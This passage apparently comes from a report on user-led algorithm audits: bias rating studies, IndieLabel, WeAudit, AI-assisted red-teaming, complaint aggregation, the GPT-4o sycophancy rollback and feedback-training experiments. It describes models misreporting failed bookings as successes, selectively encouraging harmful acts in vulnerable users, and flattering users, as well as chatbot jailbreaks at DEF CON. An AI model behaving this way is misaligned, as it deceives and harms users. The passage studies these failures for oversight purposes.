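If users' experience guides their search for bias, a developer might want to recruit people who have faced discrimination. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, with 2,179 US adults on Prolific. Each person saw four pages of image search results. One page showed only men (for "doctor" or "professor style"), one showed only heterosexual couples (for "weddings" or "romantic couples"), and one showed only white people (for "babies" or "CEO"). The fourth was a neutral page of flowers or trees. The table gives the share of each group that rated the bias as at least somewhat harmful.

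| Participants | Only men | Only heterosexual couples | Only white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| Other genders | 45% | 24% | 56% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67% | 47% | 76% |
| Other sexual orientations | 57% | 28% | 62% |
| Marginalised race | 55% | 28% | 63% |
| Other races | 62% | 35% | 66% |

Gender and sexual orientation still made a difference to the ratings after the researchers controlled for other factors. People from marginalised racial groups did not give higher ratings, even to results that showed only white people, and the researchers aren't sure why. The categories also overlap, since the "CEO" page showed only white men and people could object to it because of race or gender.

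People who often experienced discrimination gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no detectable difference. Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting these friends and relatives as "allies" so that marginalised people don't have to do all the auditing. They also suggest recruiting people who are aware of bias in society, but the evidence for that is weaker. In two of the three comparisons, people who called themselves "not very aware" gave the highest ratings, other things being equal.

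This experiment measured how people judged examples that researchers had already found. Someone might rate a page of search results showing white babies as very harmful but never think of searching for "babies". A higher harm rating also isn't necessarily more accurate.

### IndieLabel

A user can expose biased image results with a single search, but needs far more evidence to show that a comment filter misjudges comments about a whole subject. Perspective API is a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* use it to send comments to a moderator, label them or reject them. A user who wanted to show that it often misjudges comments about disability would normally have to label thousands of comments and compare her labels with its scores.

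*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a website that predicts most of the labels an auditor would otherwise have to supply. According to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool picks comments from across that range, with extra ones near the borderline, where people's opinions are most informative.

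It then uses *collaborative filtering* to predict how she would rate the remaining comments. Online shops use this method to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Here, the people whose individual ratings went into the toxicity model's training data take the place of the similar customers.

In a simplified example, the tool uses ratings from two of these people, Ana and Ben. On a scale from 0 to 4, the auditor rates one comment 4 and another 0. Ana gave the same ratings, while Ben gave them 1 and 2, so the tool gives Ana's ratings more weight, say 0.8 to Ben's 0.2. A third comment contains a slur that a community has reclaimed. Ana rated it 0 and Ben rated it 3, so the predicted rating for the auditor is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the toxicity model scores the comment at 2.8, the tool shows a large disagreement.

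The tool takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts the auditor's ratings. She then chooses a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of words, and a chart shows where her predicted ratings and the toxicity model's scores agree and differ. Each cluster of disagreements gives her a hypothesis to check, for instance that the toxicity model flags reclaimed slurs too often. She reads the comments, selects examples, and explains in a report what the toxicity model got wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

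Seventeen people without technical training, working separately, audited the model. They found problems that specialists had already reported and some that had received little attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it flagged too many harmless comments that used reclaimed slurs or discussed race or sexual assault. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case, so the developer would still have to choose between these views.

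The predictions can also be wrong. Similar predictions in jury learning were off by 0.61 points on average, so a half-point gap between auditor and model may mean nothing, although the 2.2-point gap in the example would be worth checking. Predictions will probably be worst for auditors who resemble few of the people who labelled the training data, and who may have the most to add. Reading each comment before reporting it helps auditors avoid false alarms, but it doesn't help them find faults the tool never shows.

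### WeAudit

IndieLabel auditors work alone, while WeAudit (Wesley Deng and others, 2025) lets people help one another audit image generators. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists WeAudit's six activities. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Explore | After looking at what others have tried, an auditor asks for pictures of "a nurse at work" |
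| Inspect | She sees only women, so she tries "a surgeon at work" and sees only men |
| Reflect | She considers who could be harmed if a school used these pictures |
| Report | She records both prompts, the pictures and her reasons |
| Discuss | Other auditors point out that all the surgeons are also white |
| Verify | Someone repeats the prompts to see whether the pattern holds |

Auditors can go back to an earlier activity at any point. In the example, the comment about race might lead to a new round of prompts. WeAudit also supplies worked examples for people who don't know where to start.

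Deng and others tried WeAudit with students over several weeks. According to Park and colleagues, the auditors found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and practitioners who read the reports considered them actionable and wanted to use them in their own evaluations. Four of the researchers worked on both projects, so this assessment isn't independent. The practitioners' interest doesn't show that any company corrected a model. Because the researchers evaluated WeAudit as a whole, the results don't show whether the discussion, the examples or just the extra time made the difference.

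### Giving auditors AI assistants

Park and colleagues kept WeAudit's basic sequence but gave each auditor AI agents to help with it, an approach they call Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. The auditors red-teamed a shopping assistant that the researchers had built on Gemini 2.5, a Google language model. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to expose its weaknesses.

An auditor starts by choosing a product, an imaginary shopper, and a type of failure to look for. A *scenario generator* suggests three messages and explains the strategy behind each. The auditor can send a suggestion, change it, or write something else. In one of the researchers' examples, a shopper with a windowless garage gym asks which indoor propane heater gives the most heat with the door closed. The assistant fails if it recommends a heater without mentioning the danger.

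When the conversation ends, a *detector* reads it and decides whether the assistant failed, how, and how seriously. The eight types of failure include unsafe advice, invented facts and bias. The auditor confirms or dismisses the detector's finding. A *report generator* then drafts three or four sentences for the auditor to edit and submit, and a fourth agent groups the finished reports for the company's staff.

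In February 2026, 71 students from one university course tested the system. Most had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes auditing with the agents and 12 minutes without them, trying to find as many failures as they could. About half started with the agents.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the shopping assistant | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
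| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages with a severity of high or critical | 35 | 133 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the agents' help and six had a lower one. The other 35 found nothing in either round. Individual students tried more strategies with help, but the class covered every strategy and every type of failure even without it. The agents therefore got more people to use the known strategies but did not add new ones. That could still be valuable in an audit with five people, who might otherwise all try the same thing.

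The suggestions helped most when students had no ideas of their own. Twenty-four students said they had seen attacks they might not have thought of, while ten thought their own prompts were more creative or effective. Six said they were drawn towards the generator's way of writing, including one who began to copy its style after using a few suggestions.

### Who decided that an attack had succeeded

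The rise from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent is based on the auditors' own verdicts, because no independent expert judged the conversations. A language model extracted each verdict from the auditor's notes and final report. The researchers instructed it not to evaluate the shopping assistant.

With AI help, much of the report text came from the agents, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unedited. The report generator received the detector's verdict and explanation, along with instructions to name the type of failure "violated". The model that extracted the verdicts had instructions to treat almost the same wording as a sign that the attack had succeeded. The detector's verdict could therefore pass through an unedited report into the success count, so the measure of success was not independent of the detector. Nothing similar could happen in the round without AI help.

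The detector flagged 275 of the 310 messages, or 89 per cent, but only 51 messages counted as successful attacks, so a flag alone was not enough. The low number of successes is hard to reconcile with another of Park and colleagues' results, that the auditor's failure category matched the detector's for 264 of the 275 flagged messages. Perhaps many students used the category to record what they had been testing for, even when they thought the assistant had passed. The severity ratings also suggest this, since students rated 133 messages high or critical, and at least 82 of those did not count as successes.

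The same figures could therefore come from a better audit or a worse one. Suppose the assistant failed on 16 per cent of messages in both rounds, and students working alone noticed a quarter of those failures. They would report a success rate of 4 per cent alone and up to 16 per cent with a good detector, and the extra reports would all be real. Suppose instead that the assistant failed on 4 per cent of messages in both rounds, but the students accepted the detector's false alarms on another 12 per cent. The published rates would look the same, but most of the reports made with the detector would be false and would waste the company's time.

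Something besides the suggested attacks probably raised the success rate. When students had the agents but wrote their own messages, 17 of 132 messages (12.9 per cent) succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent of those they wrote without help. The students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have judged the answers differently because they also had the detector and the drafted reports.

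Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes better attacks with changed judgments. They recommend having experts review the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. A small team could review all 558 messages. The experts should also not rely on the detector, because it runs on a version of the same model as the shopping assistant and may have the same blind spots.

Students were also less involved when the agents did the writing. One said of the assisted round, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Operators can show a similar automation bias, accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. To reduce this risk, auditors could record their own verdict before they see the detector's, and then explain any disagreement. The detector would still catch things they had missed, and the company could see how often it changed their minds.

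### A planted fault in search results

People can trust a system too much even when no AI assistant is helping them. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in Glasgow with 21 people, who searched a copy of Wikipedia using two ranking programs. BM25 finds pages containing the query's words. MonoT5, a neural network, reorders BM25's top 100 pages by meaning.

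Participants first searched for "famous doctor". BM25 returned pages that merely shared words with the query, and participants saw it as a limited tool that interpreted queries too literally. MonoT5 returned mostly biographies of doctors, which participants found much more credible. They noticed that most of these doctors were dead men, but they did not question how the program worked.

Next, participants searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and saw five results. The researchers had tampered with one of them, an unrelated biography that normally ranked 17th. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which exploited a weakness in how MonoT5 scores pages and lifted the biography into the top five. Participants accepted the list as genuine at first and grew suspicious only after facilitators had asked them several times to look more closely at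 individual results.

The study planted only one fault, its participants were volunteers from around a university who were interested in the subject, and it didn't test whether specialists would have done better. But the result fits the simple explanation that people look for the kinds of fault they already have in mind. Earlier tasks had prepared these participants to think about relevance and representation, and they found problems with both, but nothing had prepared them for a manipulated page.

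Rezk and colleagues also listed harms that participants associated with search engines, such as misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of these are general worries rather than findings about the two programs. The comments on the design were more specific. When the researchers added filters and a button that evened out representation, one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The comparison fits MonoT5, which can only reorder the pages that BM25 passes on, so no adjustment at that stage can bring back a page that BM25 left out.

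### Bounties and public red-teaming

Companies have also invited the public to look for faults in their systems. In 2021, after users had exposed the cropping problem, Twitter launched an "algorithmic bias bounty" for its cropping software, open to the public. OpenAI later ran a public contest for feedback on problematic outputs and set up a network of outside red-teamers. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, as Park and colleagues recount, over 2,000 people tried to break chatbots from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Participants found ways around the models' restrictions and got some models to give instructions for illicit acts.

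The US government and its standards agency, NIST, followed with nationwide red-teaming exercises in a more structured format. Permanent platforms such as Adversarial Nibbler, which collects prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures, now let people take part without travelling to an event. Even so, AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* describes discoveries by users as "far too rare", mainly because people lack the skills, time and resources to investigate a system thoroughly. A large event can collect thousands of attacks in a weekend, but it may attract people who enjoy breaking chatbots rather than those who depend on one for answers from a benefits office.

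### Recruiting, guiding and paying auditors

Lived experience and training help users find different faults. Experience gave DeVos's participants ideas about what to search for, and it helped IndieLabel's auditors recognise a reclaimed slur. It was little help in detecting a manipulated ranking, which users might have noticed after a short lesson on how people game search engines. An organiser with the resources for both could ask affected people to find suspicious results and specialists to work out what causes them.

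Some people in the image search experiment saw enough racial diversity on a page and overlooked its lack of other kinds of diversity, so Kingsley and colleagues recommend giving auditors a checklist of biases. But a checklist, like a generated suggestion, may keep people from looking elsewhere. It probably makes sense to let auditors search freely first and offer suggestions later to those who are stuck. Park and colleagues propose that these suggestions point to areas few auditors have explored.

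Payment can also influence what auditors report. DeVos and colleagues paid $20 for the interview, $25 for a workshop and $5 for each diary report, up to $30. Payments stopped after six reports, but participants submitted just over seven on average, so money was not their only motive. Paying for every report could still encourage weak ones. Paying only for confirmed faults, as a bounty does, would be hard on beginners, since about half of the 71 students would have earned nothing. An hourly rate pays people for careful searches even when they find no fault. The Glasgow workshops paid £40 for two and a half hours, or £16 an hour, and the image search experiment paid $12 an hour.

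Auditors may spend hours reading or writing insults. An IndieLabel audit can start from a list of slurs, and a red-teamer may have to invent a convincing request for dangerous advice. This work is hardest on the people the content targets, and they are often the ones an organiser most wants to recruit. Allies can share the work. Organisers can also blur images until an auditor chooses to see them, let auditors avoid certain subjects, and pay them in full if they stop early. Generated attacks may spare auditors from writing harmful messages, but someone still has to read the system's answers.

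### What developers need before they act

Developers often cannot act on a list of faults alone. In interviews for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), practitioners who already involved users in audits said they had trouble recruiting and motivating suitable people, guiding their work, and drawing conclusions from their reports. The practitioners also faced obstacles within their own organisations.

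Park and colleagues showed the students' reports to four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. They wanted to know the *coverage*, meaning what the students had tested and how often. Five privacy failures in ten attempts would be alarming, while five in 5,000 might be a lower priority. If nobody had tested for privacy failures, a report of none would be meaningless. One practitioner also asked who had taken part, which matters because 71 students from one course will not think of everything that older shoppers or people with disabilities would try.

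Practitioners also needed *reproducible steps*, so that they could repeat an attack after changing the system. For a language model, that means keeping the whole conversation and the model version, and repeating the attack many times, because the same message can produce different answers. If an attack works a quarter of the time and the developer has fixed nothing, a single repeat has a 75 per cent chance of failing, but eleven repeats have only about a 4 per cent chance of all failing (0.75¹¹). When AI agents help with the audit, the record should include their versions too, because a new detector could find fewer faults even if the system has not changed.

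*Severity* was harder to agree on. One practitioner looked at the most serious failures before the most frequent ones. Another began with the largest category and asked whether the problem was in the model or in a missing filter around it. A third would have escalated any failure involving privacy, fairness or company policy, however rare. A severity label alone would not have been enough for all three, particularly if the auditor had copied it from the detector. A sentence about who could be harmed, and how, would let each practitioner apply their own priorities.

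Even a thorough report gives auditors no influence over decisions unless the developer has promised to act on certain findings. Michelle Lam, who led the IndieLabel project, told Stanford HAI that she would like companies to invite audits before they release a system, when the reports can go straight to someone able to change it. If a company refuses, a third party could host the audit, but it would have to find suitable data and rely on public pressure to get anything fixed.

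## Collecting users' reports and ratings after release

An organised audit ends after a few weeks, but people keep using the system and running into faults nobody was looking for. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application from a woman with a steady income and few debts. She can complain, and the bank may correct her case. But she can't tell from one rejection whether the software made an isolated mistake or routinely turns down people like her. Someone has to compare her complaint with those of other applicants to find out.

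### How complaints become evidence of a pattern

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method in which people affected by a particular system can report bad experiences with it at any time. An administrator pools the reports and acts when they show certain patterns. The table applies this method to three cases. The first system already exists, the second comes from a study of feedback in a hospital system, and the third is hypothetical.

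| | Vaccines | AI software that writes up medical appointments | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Patients, health workers and manufacturers | Health workers who use the software | Anyone who uses ChatGPT |
| What a report contains | The vaccine, the side effect, and the patient's age and sex | A comment, the software's text and the worker's edits | The conversation and a comment |
| What pattern matters | A side effect appears more often than expected | The software repeatedly makes errors that could harm patients | A new version behaves dangerously with many users |
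| Who acts, and how | Federal health agencies investigate and warn the public | The hospital system alerts the supplier and advises staff | OpenAI restores the previous version |

What happens to the reports depends partly on who collects them. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it directly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group sees little beyond the reports and has to rely on publicity or the courts to get problems fixed. Its funding may also run out. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues cite as an example of an outside audit, no longer exists.

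Many organizations that collect complaints don't look for patterns in them. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. This can help the person who complained, much as an appeal can. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. By contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) check whether reports about a vaccine are unusually frequent, and have discovered side effects this way.

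Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how one system usually behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets all their conditions, though some narrower projects come close. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and contributed to new legislation.

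### Testing for a pattern as reports arrive

An administrator who checks the reports every day will eventually see a cluster that arose by chance. If an ordinary statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when run once, repeating it as data come in raises that chance. A *sequential test* avoids this problem by keeping a running score of the evidence.

Here is a simplified example. A group makes up 20 per cent of a system's users. If its members report as often as everyone else, each new report has a 20 per cent chance of coming from the group. The administrator wants to know whether the true share is closer to 40 per cent. The score starts at 1. Each report from the group doubles it, because such a report is twice as likely if the share is 40 per cent (0.4/0.2 = 2). Each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6/0.8). If 9 of the first 20 reports come from the group,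 the score is:

2⁹ × 0.75¹¹ ≈ 21.6

The administrator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the group's true share is 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the expected score never grows. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, however often the administrator checks it. If only 8 of the 20 reports had come from the group, the score would have been 8.1, and the administrator would have kept waiting.

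Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a more flexible test of this kind. After each report, they multiply a group's score by:

1 + λ(*x* − βμ)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and μ is the group's share of the people who could have reported. The administrator chooses β, the amount of over-representation to tolerate. With β = 2, for example, the test checks whether a group sends more than twice its share of reports. λ sets how strongly each report moves the score. The simplified example used β = 1 and λ = 1.25, which gives multipliers of 2 and 0.75. The researchers keep λ between 0 and 1 and adjust it after every report, so they don't have to guess a figure such as 40 per cent in advance.

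They also test many groups at once, since nobody knows beforehand which one the system will harm. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm the same, they multiply the threshold by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 580. Because the score grows by multiplication, this would only about double the number of reports needed, from 20 to roughly 42, if the group kept sending about 45 per cent of them. Small groups are harder to protect because, when two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first.

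### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2, and allowed a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. With the reports in their original order, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest added risk.

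The test might therefore have identified the group sooner, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. In early 2021, an administrator would have needed a reason to examine myocarditis, perhaps doctors' first case studies.

Their other example used 2019 mortgage data, in which journalists had found racial disparities in loan approvals. No one had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated complaints. They used data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to detect one harm, the rejection of applicants whose debts were low relative to their income. They tried three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain, and ran the simulation 100 times under each, with the reports in random order.

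| Who complains | Average reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True risk of the flagged group (average = 1) | Average reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In all three cases, the test flagged groups that did suffer more unjustified rejections. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 meant waiting for 11 to 26 times as many reports, so the researchers recommend starting with a low β. An administrator can then rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β without invalidating the test.

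A faster test that used an approximation was less reliable. When people with poor finances complained most and β was 1.6, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the true risk of the groups it flagged averaged only 1.05.

### When some groups report more readily than others

The test shows when a group sends a disproportionate number of reports, but this doesn't always mean that the system harms the group more. In the simplified example, suppose the system harms everyone equally but members of the group are 2.7 times as likely as other users to report it. They would then send 40 per cent of the reports. If the system instead harmed them twice as often, but they were half as likely as other users to report each harm, they would send 20 per cent and the administrator would see nothing unusual. Welfare recipients who fear losing their benefits could easily under-report harm in this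 way.

Dai and colleagues show how to allow for over-reporting. Suppose the administrator assumes that no group's ratio of reports to actual harms is more than *b* times the average. If a group sends at least β times its proportionate share of reports, the system must harm it at least β/*b* times as often as average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, that is 1.4 times as often.

Reports alone aren't enough to check whether the assumption about *b* is correct. In the mortgage simulations, the highest ratio for any group was 1.4 times the average when people with healthy finances complained most, and 2.7 times when people with poor finances did. A *b* of 1.25 would have been too low in every simulation. A larger *b* would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help detect harm to a group that doesn't report it.

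To find groups that don't report their problems, the administrator needs information from outside the reports. It could ask a random sample of users whether they had a problem and whether they reported it. It could also check a sample of reports to see how many describe real harm. Dai and colleagues, in their 2026 framework, suggest offering a report button after each interaction and letting friends and relatives report. These steps may bring in people who would never search for a complaint form, though they could also change who reports most.

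The administrator also has to know what share of users belongs to each group. A bank has some of this information about its applicants, but an outside organisation may not. People can also flood any open channel with false reports, as they do when they "bomb" a product with bad reviews.

Without an official channel, people often complain on social media, where funny or shocking examples spread fastest. In April 2025, ChatGPT users posted conversations in which a new version of GPT-4o had validated conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no similar public response to these reports. They think the problem was harder to fix, but also suspect that individual stories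 on Reddit put less pressure on the company than thousands of posts about the same fault.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating takes less effort than a report, but it doesn't explain what was good or bad. Developers can use ratings to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one of those signals comes from users' ratings, users influence the model's behaviour without choosing any rule for it.

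OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with a GPT-4o update that the company released over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

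The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

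Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But it had done well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released it because those users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because, like that signal, it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so an answer that pleased people for the wrong reasons could score well in both.

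*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, and to give more weight to testers' judgment. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

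### Experiments on training with user feedback

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, how such training could fail. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to provide it.

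The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give those users harmful encouragement while advising the other 98 per cent responsibly. If it had treated everyone alike, harmful encouragement would have lost it more approval than it gained. But users' descriptions of themselves helped it distinguish the two groups, so it could win approval from both. A developer who checked a few random conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

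Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either after the harmful training.

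Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiments can't show how many real people would. They argue that a small minority plausibly would, since people may like an answer before they discover its consequences.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested a milder version with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

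| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly and when the user wasn't leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, per 100,000 answers, users gave 28 more hearts, but about 2,080 more answers contained "bye".

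Han and colleagues regard the results as promising and consider the middle version a reasonable balance. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But only about one answer in a thousand received a heart, and those were mostly cheerful. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which should discourage needless goodbyes.

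Later work at Meta used ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Its developers tried five kinds of user feedback, including hearts and written comments, but used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select training examples. They regard the use of such feedback in reinforcement learning as an open question.

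The developers also had trouble with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons of answers. It scored the answers of version 12 of the chatbot higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on users' prompts, yet active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9 per cent. The developers now treat a rate above 65 per cent as a warning that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This precaution wouldn't necessarily catch sycophancy, because their main measure of success was engagement, and people may well keep talking to a character that flatters them.

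Ratings are probably safer to use for finding problems than as a training target. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reviewer can read the conversation and identify the fault, whereas training on the rating only makes similar answers less likely.

### Whether "not interested" buttons work

Recommendation systems also guess what people like from what they do, such as which videos they finish. Many platforms let users correct these guesses with a button. On TikTok, users can mark a video "Not interested", but the option is in the Share menu or appears after a long press, so many people may never find it.

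Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of this button, reported in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They used automated TikTok accounts on simulated phones to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. After an account had searched for cooking and watched 25 of the resulting videos, 89 of the next 200 videos in its feed were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to try different responses from the same starting point.

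In the first comparison, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos, even though the accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

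Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. The button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting them.

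| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Someone who starts watching cooking videos again after asking to see fewer may be glad when the recommendations return. But a person trying to give up gambling might want an earlier request for fewer betting videos to outweigh one evening of watching them, and the button offers no way to ask for that.

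People who find the button useless may be right despite these results. The automated accounts rejected every video they recognised as being on the topic, for 200 videos in a row, which few people would do. They also never liked a video, followed anyone or developed a new interest. A person who uses the button only twice may keep seeing diet videos.

The findings may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on the platform's personalisation after three years and got markedly different results. Small changes in the chosen topics or in how often the accounts acted also changed the results. TikTok could weaken the button at any time, and users would have trouble noticing unless researchers kept repeating the test.

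## Letting staff overrule a system's recommendations

People usually complain about a system after it has affected them, but an operator can often intervene sooner. A caseworker who thinks a family's risk score is misleading can overrule the recommendation before an investigator visits. Such an *override* gives her control over one decision, which is more than most advisory panels get, but not over how the system scores the next family.

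### When overruling helps

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 800 right, and staff overrule 100. With only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one. If 60 of those 100 recommendations were wrong, staff fix 60 errors and introduce 40 new ones, so the number of correct decisions rises to 820. If staff pick the 100 at random, only about 20 will be wrong, and the total falls to about 740. Overruling improves accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases staff overrule.

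Overruling a system's recommendations improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled recommendations are wrong. This is harder to achieve with a more accurate system. If the system errs in 20 per cent of cases, the share of errors among the overruled cases must be more than 2.5 times what random choice would give, and if it errs in 5 per cent, more than ten times what random choice would give. Staff who rightly overruled an old tool may therefore do harm if they overrule its more accurate replacement just as often.

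The 50 per cent threshold also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a child-protection agency considers one missed case of serious neglect as bad as five needless investigations. A caseworker should then investigate against the system's advice if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the family needs investigating. She should reject a recommendation to investigate only if she is more than five-sixths sure that the family doesn't. Parents who have been through a needless investigation might choose a different ratio.

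### Allegheny County's screening tool

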